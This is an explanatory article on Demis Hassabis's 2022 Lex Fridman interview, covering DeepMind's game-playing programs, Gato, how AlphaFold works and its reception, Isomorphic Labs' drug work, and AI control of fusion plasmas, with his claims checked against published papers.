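# Demis Hassabis on AlphaFold and the road to AGI: the Lex Fridman interview of July 2022

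## The interview and DeepMind's path to it, 2010 to 2022

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who was a junior chess star and then a video game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. He co-founded the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and was its chief executive when he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, on 1 July 2022. The audio edition of the interview, episode 299, *Demis Hassabis* (2022), runs to 2 hours and 17 minutes. Hassabis and Fridman start with the Turing test and video games, then discuss simulation, consciousness, AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins), the founding of the company, nuclear fusion and quantum chemistry. In the last 45 minutes they discuss the origin of life, aliens, whether an AI could be conscious, power, and the meaning of life.

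At the time of the interview, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was two years old. It was the best-known large model, meaning a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text or other data to predict what comes next. DeepMind had published Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption pictures and move a robot arm, only that May. ChatGPT would not be released for another five months, and few people outside the field had ever talked to a language model.

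The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's website has a machine-generated transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode. The transcript gets names wrong, giving the host as "Lux Readman", the guest as "Damas Ashabis" and, at one point, Gato as "God". It also has no speaker labels, so readers have to work out from context who is talking. For example, the remark that prediction seems fundamental to intelligence is almost certainly Fridman's.

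### The plan of 2010

DeepMind's two-step mission statement was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis told the Lex Fridman Podcast that investors gave him strange looks when he pitched this in 2010, and that he found only "a few kooky people" to back it. Academics were also skeptical. At MIT, where he had been a postdoctoral researcher around that time, the common view was that people had tried hard at AI in the 1990s, mostly with systems of logical rules, and that it didn't work. The founders eventually stopped mentioning the plan to their professors.

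Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg thought several developments made 2010 a good time to start DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had recently succeeded with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and by Hassabis's account nobody in industry had noticed. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error towards a reward, looked as if it would scale up. Over the previous decade, neuroscientists had learned enough from brain scanning to offer hints about architectures and algorithms, though not enough for anyone to copy the brain's wiring. The games industry had made graphics chips cheap, and they happened to suit the arithmetic of neural networks.

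The last piece was AIXI, a mathematical theory of an ideal agent that Legg had worked on with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hassabis had been waiting for something that would do for artificial general intelligence (AGI) what Turing's work had done for computer science. Nobody can build AIXI, because it assumes infinite computing power and memory, but it gave DeepMind a precise target in the form of a reinforcement learner.

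Hassabis also had a biological reason for favouring reinforcement learning. In the late 1990s neuroscientists found that the dopamine system in monkeys carries out something like temporal difference learning, a method in which the learner keeps correcting its forecast of future reward using newer forecasts. If primate brains learn this way, the method can achieve at least a great deal. Hassabis was explaining all of this as a founder, twelve years later and after the bet had succeeded, so the reasoning was probably less tidy in 2010.

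### Why games, and what each program did without

DeepMind began with games because they made research fast. Hassabis says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the reward in a game is easy to specify because there is a score or a winner. He adds that researchers can measure a system against human skill, which in Go has developed over thousands of years, and test it against the world's best players. A laboratory can also run millions of games in parallel, so it never runs short of data. Hassabis hired engineers he knew from the games industry to build all this quickly. Most problems outside games have no score or perfect simulator, so later work would be harder.

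The best-known product of this approach is a line of four programs, each needing less human input than the one before. The first, AlphaGo, in 2015 and 2016, initially learned from databases of human games because DeepMind wanted it to reach world-champion level at Go "no matter how we did it", as Hassabis puts it. Programmers had never found good hand-written rules for judging a Go position, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, so the knowledge had to come from examples or from play.

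AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games. It started from random moves and improved by playing against itself, which is called self-play. It still relied on some knowledge of Go. A Go position means the same thing when the board is rotated or reflected, and DeepMind used this to turn every training position into eight.

AlphaZero dropped that trick, because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) have no such symmetry: pawns only move forward. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a learning loop short enough to set out here. A neural network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A tree search then runs 800 simulations from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and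 that the search has not yet visited much, and it returns an improved set of move probabilities, π. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result, z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes inaccurate predictions of the result, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the third penalizes large parameters. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better move probabilities to learn from.

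AlphaZero used nearly identical settings for chess, shogi and Go. In chess, it played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It famously overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the practice games. In shogi, it beat Elmo, the leading program, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40, but that version had trained for only three days and a much stronger one existed.

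*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. Hassabis goes further in the interview and says that it could play any two-player game from scratch. Silver and colleagues tested it on three games, in all of which both players see the whole board, and trained a separate network for each. They also gave the program the rules, which its search used to determine the position after a move, when a game was over and who had won.

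MuZero, the last of the four, learned a substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, split the job into three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The third predicts from a hidden state which moves look good and how things are likely to turn out. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, because training only requires the predicted rewards, moves and outcomes to match what the search and the real game produced.

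MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero could not have competed because it had no simulator of them to search with. "Without the rules" is slightly generous, because the program still received a list of legal moves for the actual position and did without one only when looking ahead. In Go, the learned model still worked well in searches a hundred times longer than those used in training, but in Atari extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, presumably because the model's predictions were less accurate.

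Hassabis doubts that DeepMind could have built MuZero first. Mastering Go alone was hard enough when most people thought it was a decade away, and the team learned a great deal from building AlphaGo. He calls AI an engineering science because researchers have to build a system before they can study it.

### What would count as general

Hassabis was at university in 1997 when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov impressed him more than the machine did. Kasparov could play chess about as well as Deep Blue and could also ride a bicycle, speak several languages and do politics, while Deep Blue couldn't play noughts and crosses. Hassabis told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Deep Blue lacked generality and the ability to learn.

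Hassabis uses the term AGI to mean, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across the whole range of tasks. He does not think the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, can establish that. He sees Alan Turing's 1950 paper as more of a thought experiment than a formal test, since it doesn't specify how much the judge knows or how long the questioning lasts. People had already claimed that a very ordinary chatbot pretending to be a child had passed. Hassabis would instead test a system on thousands of tasks, perhaps eventually millions, covering the whole "cognitive space", to see whether it reached human level or better.

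Hassabis grants that Turing had the right idea, if it is extended from text to actions and creativity. His own proposal has gaps similar to Turing's. He doesn't say who would choose the tasks, whether the human standard is an average person or an expert, or how many tasks a system could fail and still pass. Still, his test is much harder to cheat, because charm in conversation would count for only a small part of it.

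By that standard, the AlphaGo line had a limitation. One method could master many games, but a network trained to play chess could not play Go. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction and introduces Gato, a single network trained with one set of parameters on many kinds of tasks at once.

Gato handled every task by predicting the next item in a sequence. DeepMind converted words, button presses and robots' joint movements into tokens, the numbered units that language models work with, and cut images into small square patches. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, then processed the sequence and predicted what came next. When the next item was an action, a program decoded it, carried it out and added the new observation to the sequence, and the network made another prediction. A demonstration at the start of the sequence identified the task.

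Gato's training data covered 604 tasks. For the control tasks, DeepMind recorded specialist reinforcement learning agents, one set for each environment, and kept the episodes that came reasonably close to the specialist's best. Gato learned to reproduce their actions. DeepMind had spent years removing the need for expert examples from AlphaGo's successors, but Gato relied on them again, this time with machines as the experts. Reed and colleagues say they chose this method for simplicity and that reinforcement learning could work in principle.

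Gato got more than half of the specialist's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks. It equalled or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size and design that trained only on Atari did so on 44, so training on many kinds of task hurt Gato's Atari play. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong. It could attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few to learn most new tasks from a demonstration, so the researchers had to retrain it a little for each new task.

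If learning one task doesn't help with another, a generalist network is just many specialists combined. The evidence that Gato's tasks helped one another was mixed. Reed and colleagues tested whether Gato could use a robot arm to stack blue blocks on green ones after seeing only red stacked on blue. With 500 human demonstrations it reached 60% success, while a network with no previous training reached 0.5%. In tests on four tasks left out of the original training, a smaller version of Gato benefited from its full range of experience on two. On a third, experience of similar tasks alone worked just as well. On the fourth, Atari boxing, a network with no previous training did better. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks.

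Three years later, *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still ranked Gato as the agent with the most diverse training in decision-making tasks. But it also described researchers moving away from Gato's approach because training such an agent from scratch takes so much computing. They were instead starting from large models that already handle text and images.

### Necessary, perhaps not sufficient

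Hassabis called Gato DeepMind's most general agent so far and "just the beginning". Reed and colleagues kept it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot without delay. PaLM, a language model from the same spring, had 540 billion. When Reed and colleagues compared three sizes of Gato, the larger models did better with the same amount of training data. Hassabis said that DeepMind was already scaling it up.

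Fridman asked whether people looking back in 200 years would say that ideas or engineering had solved intelligence. Hassabis said it would be both, in proportions that changed over time. Ideas mattered most in the early years, and he counted three or four huge leaps since 2010, mentioning deep reinforcement learning and transformers. He expected engineering and data to matter more as AGI got closer. GPT-3 and its successors had convinced him that large models were clearly a necessary part of the solution but "perhaps not sufficient", and he thought "maybe" a few more leaps were still to come.

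That is a hedged position, and he didn't say at this point what the missing leaps might be. But it does commit him to the claim that any route to AGI would include large models, which plenty of researchers in 2022 would have disputed. Later in the conversation he said that DeepMind had been surprised by how well these models worked, which he put down to a failure of imagination. He thought a person can just about imagine having read all of Wikipedia, but not the whole internet.

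## AlphaFold: how it worked and what followed

Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that DeepMind had only ever used games as a way to build general learning systems for real problems, especially scientific ones. He called AlphaFold the "first big proof point" that this could work, and probably the most meaningful system the company had built.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Genes specify their order, and in the cell the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. A chemist designing a drug to block a protein needs to know its shape to find where on the protein's surface the drug could bind.

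Christian Anfinsen won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for showing that a protein's amino acid sequence basically determines its shape. According to the Nobel Committee for Chemistry's *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), he found that a protein he had unfolded would always refold into the same shape. A computer should therefore be able to work out the shape from the sequence. Hassabis compares this idea to Fermat's last theorem, because Anfinsen said it should be possible but not how to do it.

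Biologists badly wanted such a shortcut. Hassabis's rule of thumb is that finding one protein's structure by experiment takes a PhD student an entire PhD. The Nobel Committee counts over 200 million known protein sequences but only about 200,000 structures.

### Levinthal's paradox

In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying all the possibilities. In a chain of 100 amino acids, the backbone can rotate at two places in each amino acid, which makes 200 angles. If each angle has just three stable settings, the chain has 3²⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 10⁹⁵. At a trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take more than 10⁶⁵ times the age of the universe, yet real proteins often fold in a fraction of a second.

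On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis said that an average protein has maybe 2,000 amino acids and 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. The 10³⁰⁰ figure comes from Levinthal's *How to Fold Graciously* (1969). That paper describes proteins with 2,000 atoms, so Hassabis probably mixed up atoms and amino acids. Levinthal based his estimate on a chain of 150 amino acids, with 300 rotations along the chain and 150 more angles in the side chains. Ten settings for each of the 300 rotations would already give 10³⁰⁰ shapes. With three settings for each of two rotations per amino acid, a chain of 2,000 amino acids would have about 10¹⁹⁰⁸ shapes.

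The slip doesn't affect the argument, since every version of the number is far too large for an exhaustive search. The Nobel Committee's figure for 100 residues is 10⁴⁷, roughly what three settings per residue would give.

Levinthal estimated that a protein has time to pass through at most 10⁸ shapes before it reaches its final one. He suggested that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable pieces, which then guide how the rest folds. A program that predicts only the final shape doesn't need a theory of how folding happens.

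### How AlphaFold 2 works

By 2010, researchers had folded several small proteins correctly by simulating the forces between their atoms, but the method took far too much computing for larger ones. The alternative was to infer a protein's shape from its evolution. Many species have slightly different versions of the same protein, and if two residues touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one tends to be accompanied by a compensating mutation in the other. Residues that change together are therefore probably neighbours in the folded shape, even when they are far apart along the chain.

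AlphaFold 1, DeepMind's 2018 system, used the type of network common in image recognition to turn these correlations into a map of the likely distances between residues. A separate procedure then looked for a shape that fitted the map. DeepMind replaced this design in AlphaFold 2, which *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail.

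AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per residue. It can also use the known structures of similar proteins as templates. A second table, the pair representation, stores what the network has inferred about the relationship between each pair of residues.

The two tables then go through 48 network blocks called Evoformers, each of which passes information between the tables in both directions. The updates within the pair table work on triangles of residues. If residue A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the entries for the first two pairs help correct the third. Without these updates, the table could easily describe an object that can't exist in three dimensions.

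Next, the structure module builds the shape. It represents the backbone of each residue as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. These bodies all start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them in repeated steps. It can break the chain while doing so, which lets it improve every part of the protein at once. Small networks then predict the side chains, and a conventional physics program corrects unrealistic bonds without making the structure more accurate.

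To train the network, DeepMind needed a measure of how wrong a shape was. Suppose residue i has orientation Rᵢ and position tᵢ, and atom j is at xⱼ. Measured from that residue, the atom is at Rᵢ⁻¹(xⱼ − tᵢ). The error is the distance between this and the same quantity in the experimental structure, marked here with primes:

dᵢⱼ = ‖Rᵢ⁻¹(xⱼ − tᵢ) − R′ᵢ⁻¹(x′ⱼ − t′ᵢ)‖

Training reduces these errors across all residues and atoms, with large errors capped. The measure also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a distance map alone cannot do because both have the same distances.

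The program then feeds its output back into the network three times, so a protein goes through the 48 blocks four times in all. Jumper and colleagues looked at the intermediate shapes and found that some proteins settled within the first few blocks, but a small coronavirus protein called ORF8 kept changing until nearly the end.

AlphaFold 2 also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 70 generally means the backbone is right, and above 90 the side chains are mostly right too. These scores are nearly as important to users as the shape, because they show which parts to trust.

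Hassabis stresses how little data DeepMind had, about 150,000 known structures after 40 years of experiments. DeepMind added to it with a method called self-distillation. A trained network predicted structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and the researchers kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and the rest from experiments. Hassabis says this was critical to making AlphaFold work, but Jumper and colleagues say only that it improved accuracy considerably, and that the network could reach high accuracy when trained on experimental structures alone.

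AlphaZero succeeded without human knowledge, but protein folding offers no opponent to practise against, so DeepMind had to build some knowledge into AlphaFold. Hassabis mentions more than 30 component algorithms and built-in constraints on things like bond angles. The constraints were looser than this suggests. The triangles and rigid bodies are part of the design, but the network could violate the geometry of the bonds between residues, and only a penalty late in training discouraged this. It also learned to form hydrogen bonds without being given a rule for them.

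He also credits end-to-end learning. AlphaFold 1 predicted the distance map, and a hand-designed step then turned it into a structure. AlphaFold 2 outputs the positions of the atoms, so training on errors in the final shape can improve every part of the network. In his experience, a system usually learns the constraints better than its designers can specify them.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence and related sequences, but Hassabis leaves out the latter when he says it goes straight from sequence to structure. Accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences. A real protein folds without information from related sequences, so AlphaFold's method is not quite what Anfinsen had in mind. "A matter of seconds" is also optimistic for most proteins. On one graphics processor, the network took about a minute for 384 residues and two hours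 for 2,500, not counting the database search.

### The blind test and the human proteome

Claims about protein structure prediction are unusually easy to check because of the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a competition that John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994. Every two years, the organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet published. The teams submit predictions, and the organisers compare them with the experimental structures.

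The main score is roughly the percentage of residues that are close enough to their true positions, averaged over several definitions of "close enough". For the hardest proteins, the best average score stayed below 40 up to 2016. AlphaFold 1 raised it to about 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached about 90 in 2020 at CASP14, the competition's 14th round. The Nobel Committee for Chemistry treats a score of 90 as comparable to an experimental result, since experiments contain errors too.

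At CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms across 87 protein domains (sections that fold independently), compared with 2.8 for the next best of the 146 entries. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The error measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of residues for every team. DeepMind then ran its own test on 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match in the training data, and the median error was 1.46 ångströms.

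Hassabis says DeepMind predicted "the whole human proteome", meaning every protein in the human body, over Christmas. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports a structure for 98.5% of human proteins, but only 58.0% of all residues had a confident prediction and 35.7% a very confident one. Experiments had covered 17% of residues. For 43.8% of proteins, at least three quarters of the chain had a confident prediction.

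Many of the remaining residues may have no fixed shape to predict. Biologists call such regions disordered, and an earlier estimate put 37% to 50% of human residues in them. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that low confidence scores from AlphaFold identified disordered regions about as well as the leading specialised program did. But a low score can also mean that AlphaFold failed.

### Did it solve protein folding?

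Fridman introduces AlphaFold 2 as the system that "solved protein folding". Many structural biologists objected to that description when DeepMind announced its CASP14 result, because AlphaFold predicts a protein's final structure but doesn't explain how the protein folds into it, which is the subject of Levinthal's paradox. The Nobel Committee also treats these two problems as different. The intermediate shapes in the network can look like a protein folding, but the network learned from finished structures, and there is no particular reason to think that real proteins take the same route.

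The distinction matters in medicine. Hassabis mentions the conjecture that Alzheimer's disease is caused by a misfolded protein, and predicting a protein's normal shape doesn't explain why it would misfold.

Critics also complain that AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a single fixed structure, even though proteins move. DeepMind trained it to predict the structure most likely to appear in the public archive of experimental results, but many proteins change shape when they bind to something. It is also much less accurate for chains whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins. Much experimental work remains, and *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* presents the program as a complement to NMR, a laboratory technique that can observe proteins in motion.

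The usual reply is that biologists had long used "the protein folding problem" to cover prediction too. Jumper and colleagues claim only the "structure prediction component" of it, and Hassabis defines the problem that way in the interview. He also says that "biology is dynamic" and that AlphaFold is just the beginning. The Nobel Committee made a narrower claim than Fridman's, that DeepMind had solved structure prediction for single protein chains to within about one ångström. That claim is much easier to defend, although proteins with few known relatives remain an exception.

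In *Starting at Go*, the cell biologist Rothman (2023) says AlphaFold accurately predicts the structures of the vast majority of proteins, which is generous given the figures for human proteins. He also notes that it depended on decades of experimental work. Without the structures that PhD students had found and shared, DeepMind would have had nothing to train it on.

Fridman guessed in the interview that something like AlphaFold would be part of a future Nobel Prize. A little over two years later, Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, shared half of the 2024 prize in chemistry, as Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* (2024) reports. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who works on the reverse problem of finding a sequence that folds into a chosen shape. In 2003 his team designed a 93-residue protein with a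 fold that nobody had seen in nature.

### What DeepMind gave away

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021 and put its predictions in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Hassabis told Lex Fridman that the system had more uses than DeepMind could imagine, so giving it away was the best way to speed up research. He said the company had first consulted 30 bioethicists and other experts to make sure the release was safe.

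By Hassabis's count, 500,000 researchers had used AlphaFold within a year, which he thought was almost every biologist in the world. His favourite example of its use was the nuclear pore complex, a huge ring of proteins that controls what enters and leaves the cell nucleus. Biologists had worked on its structure for decades, but their data were too blurred and incomplete to determine it. Four groups solved it at about the same time by fitting AlphaFold's predictions into the experimental data.

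On 28 July 2022, four weeks after the interview, DeepMind expanded the database from about a million structures to more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein. By February 2026, over 3 million people had used it, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026), the drug company Hassabis founded within Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2021. Either there are far more biologists than Hassabis thought, or many users are not professional biologists.

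Hassabis had also warned that "not everything will be open source". He expected to develop some later work commercially, to attract more resources for it, and said safety and ethics would matter too. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic published in *Nature* in May 2024, was the first big test of this. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. Its structure module is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. The module starts with randomly placed atoms and gradually moves them into position.

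This time DeepMind published a description of the method without the code and offered a limited number of free predictions through a website. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter of protest, because other scientists could not properly check or build on a system they couldn't run. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so that November, but only for non-commercial use, and academics had to apply for the trained parameters.

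Isomorphic has been more secretive about its successor system, IsoDDE. In February 2026 it published a 27-page report on what the system could do, and Scientific American reported that scientists building open alternatives had to guess how to match it. The work became less open as it got closer to drug development, much as Hassabis had warned.

### The virtual cell

Hassabis regarded AlphaFold as the first step towards a virtual cell, a simulation good enough to replace many laboratory experiments. He had been discussing the idea with the biologist Paul Nurse for 20 years, and after AlphaFold he told Nurse that it was time to try. He planned to predict how proteins interact with each other and with other molecules, then whole pathways, and eventually the cell. He called it "my dream, maybe in the next 10 years", which would mean around 2032.

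Hassabis thought biology was too messy for anyone to describe a cell with laws as elegant as Newton's, so a program would have to learn the rules from data. AlphaFold 3 made good progress on the first stage of the plan, but the later stages have been harder.

Researchers now use the term "virtual cell model" mostly for models that do something narrower than Hassabis described. These models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells, and predict how that activity will change if someone switches off a gene or adds a drug. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of them against deliberately simple baselines in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five of the seven were foundation models, large networks trained on broad data for many uses. None of the seven beat the baselines, one of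 which predicted the effect of changing two genes by adding up the effects of changing each one.

The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports similar results from many other tests, but the models do better on some newer measures, and the review treats the question as open. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a useful prediction.

Google DeepMind, as the company is now called, published a stronger result on 1 December 2026, with Hassabis among the authors. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on 564 million single-cell measurements. In 32 test settings, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal. Predicting the average response every time recovered 33%, and the best comparable published model recovered 31%. CellGemma learns how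 each case differs from the average response, so it starts from the baseline that competing models had failed to beat.

The team also used CellGemma roughly as Hassabis had imagined in 2022. They wanted thyroid cancer cells to carry more of a surface protein that engineered immune cells can attack. They used the model to screen 15,000 compounds, then tested some of its suggestions in the laboratory. Some compounds raised levels of the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. DeepMind's comparison is the first good sign that the approach can beat simple averages across many kinds of intervention, but the company ran it itself, and predicting gene activity is still a long way from simulating a cell.

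Experiments still matter a great deal in this field. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual virtual cell competition. All of the top seven teams in 2026 used real experiments, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Less than half of Hassabis's ten years has passed, and a virtual cell in his sense looks possible by 2032 but far from assured.

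### Drugs in a tenth of the time

Hassabis said it takes roughly ten years to get from identifying a target, usually a protein, to having a drug candidate. He said this could "maybe" be ten times shorter if most of the work happened on a computer. He was talking about the stage before human trials, which take several more years.

Isomorphic Labs is Hassabis's attempt to discover new drugs. AlphaFold 3 was less accurate on structures unlike those in its training data, which is a serious problem for that work. The company says its IsoDDE system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in a public test of how drug-like molecules fit into proteins. It also reports that IsoDDE predicts how tightly a molecule will bind more accurately than slow physics-based methods. IsoDDE also located a hidden pocket on a protein called cereblon from the protein's sequence alone. Experimenters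 had found that pocket only recently, after researchers had believed for 15 years that there was one main way to target cereblon with a drug. These are the company's own results, and outsiders can't run the system to check them.

Isomorphic has convinced investors, raising $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November, for a total of $7.7 billion, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). The last two were the biotech sector's largest funding rounds of 2026, according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026).

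The company has not yet tested a drug in people. In its November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, and Hassabis said the money would help move the first programmes towards clinical trials. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, says that searches for suitable molecules now take days instead of years, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026). If so, that one stage is already far more than ten times faster. But Isomorphic did not say in either of its 2026 announcements how long any single drug had taken from target to candidate, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether Hassabis's tenfold forecast is coming true.

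Other companies are further along, but no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people in the industry disagree about whether it should count as an AI drug.

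## AGI as a tool for science, and when it was expected

Hassabis wanted to use AI in science well beyond biology. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that energy and climate, along with disease, were among the areas where AI could help most. DeepMind had spent the past year or two on "dream projects" he had been collecting for years. His list also included better batteries and room-temperature superconductors.

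### How he chose problems

Hassabis said that when DeepMind enters a new field, it looks for the best experts to work with and asks them what is holding the field back. It then picks a bottleneck that current AI methods could address and that is also interesting as AI research. A simulator helps a great deal, because a system can practise in it much as AlphaZero practised chess.

His main example was nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped reactor that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles so hot that no material could contain it. The plasma is unstable, so a controller has to keep adjusting the magnets. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, agreed to let DeepMind use its test reactor and a simulator of the reactor.

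Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. The operators first set targets for the plasma, such as its position, shape and electric current. A formula converts the error on each target into a score between 0 and 1, then combines the scores into one reward, with extra weight on the worst score. If the simulated plasma breaks a safety limit, the run ends with a large penalty.

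Two neural networks, an actor and a critic, then train in the simulator. The actor receives about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of the reactor's 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each choice, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor. Only the actor runs on the real reactor. It has to be small because it has 50 millionths of a second to compute each command, while the critic can be larger and have a memory. Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator at once and usually took one to three days.

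A controller can easily learn to exploit a simulator's errors and then fail on the real machine. To prevent this, the researchers added delays and noise to the simulated sensors and varied properties such as the plasma's electrical resistance from run to run, without giving the actor the values. They also penalized the actor for entering conditions they knew the simulator handled badly. They then used the actor to control the reactor with no further training.

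In the basic test, which lasted about a second, the typical error in the plasma's outline was 0.75 centimetres, within the goal of 2. The method also produced elongated plasmas, which hold heat better but are harder to stabilize. In one experiment the controller kept two separate plasmas, called droplets, in the vessel at the same time for 200 milliseconds.

Hassabis's account of this on the podcast is loose in places. The older controllers used live feedback to correct the plasma's position and current, and usually its shape, although he said they were hard-coded and couldn't react to the plasma in the moment. Their drawback was that engineers had to redo much of the design for every new shape. He also described droplets as better for producing energy, but Degrave and colleagues present them as a new configuration to explore, and say existing methods could probably have stabilized them with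 much more work. Hassabis spoke of holding plasmas for a record time, but the 200 milliseconds was the planned length of the droplet experiment.

He called this "one of the problems of fusion sort of solved", which is fair if the problem is designing controllers for a research reactor. A power station would have to hold its plasma for far longer than a second. Papers by other researchers have since applied machine learning to related problems, including *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) and *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025). The second paper used the same Swiss reactor.

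Hassabis's other example was the behaviour of electrons, which determines the properties of materials. Exact simulations are practical only for very small molecules, so DeepMind trained a network to improve the approximations that chemists use for larger ones.

He has since made his rule more precise. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a Google colleague, he lists three conditions: the problem must involve searching a huge number of combinations, there must be enough data or a simulator to learn from, and there must be a clear objective to maximize or minimize. He also prefers "root node" problems, whose solution opens up whole branches of research. Protein structure prediction met all of these conditions, but they only help with finding a good answer to a question somebody has already asked.

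### Interpolation, extrapolation, invention

Fridman asked in 2022 whether an AI could design a game that people would find compelling. Hassabis defined creativity as coming up with something original that is useful for a purpose, and he answered by describing three levels of it.

The lowest level is interpolation, or averaging known examples. A system that has seen millions of pictures of cats can produce an average-looking cat. The next level is extrapolation, and Hassabis's example was Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. People had played Go for thousands of years without thinking of that move. The highest level is invention, which would mean coming up with Go itself, or a game as good. He said AI could interpolate and extrapolate but could not yet invent.

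Hassabis thought part of the obstacle was stating the task. He would ask a human designer for a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master, and that can be finished in three or four hours. He said nobody could give an AI system such a request in 2022 because the systems lacked abstract concepts that they truly understood and could combine.

That part of his argument was soon out of date, because five months later anyone could type exactly that request into ChatGPT. But a program that accepts the request still needs a way to tell whether a new game is deep or beautiful, and those qualities have no clear score, as winning at Go does.

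### Galileo and the telescope

Fridman also asked whether an AI would ever undeniably earn a Nobel Prize. Hassabis said it depended on who set the goals, came up with the hypotheses and chose the problems. In 2022 people did all three. He compared AlphaFold to Galileo's telescope. Galileo built the instrument and used it, so he gets the credit. Hassabis saw AI systems as "the ultimate tools for science", even though they learn for themselves.

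To earn the prize, an AI would have to come up with something like general relativity without a scientist specifying the problem. Hassabis compares this to inventing Go rather than finding a good move in it.

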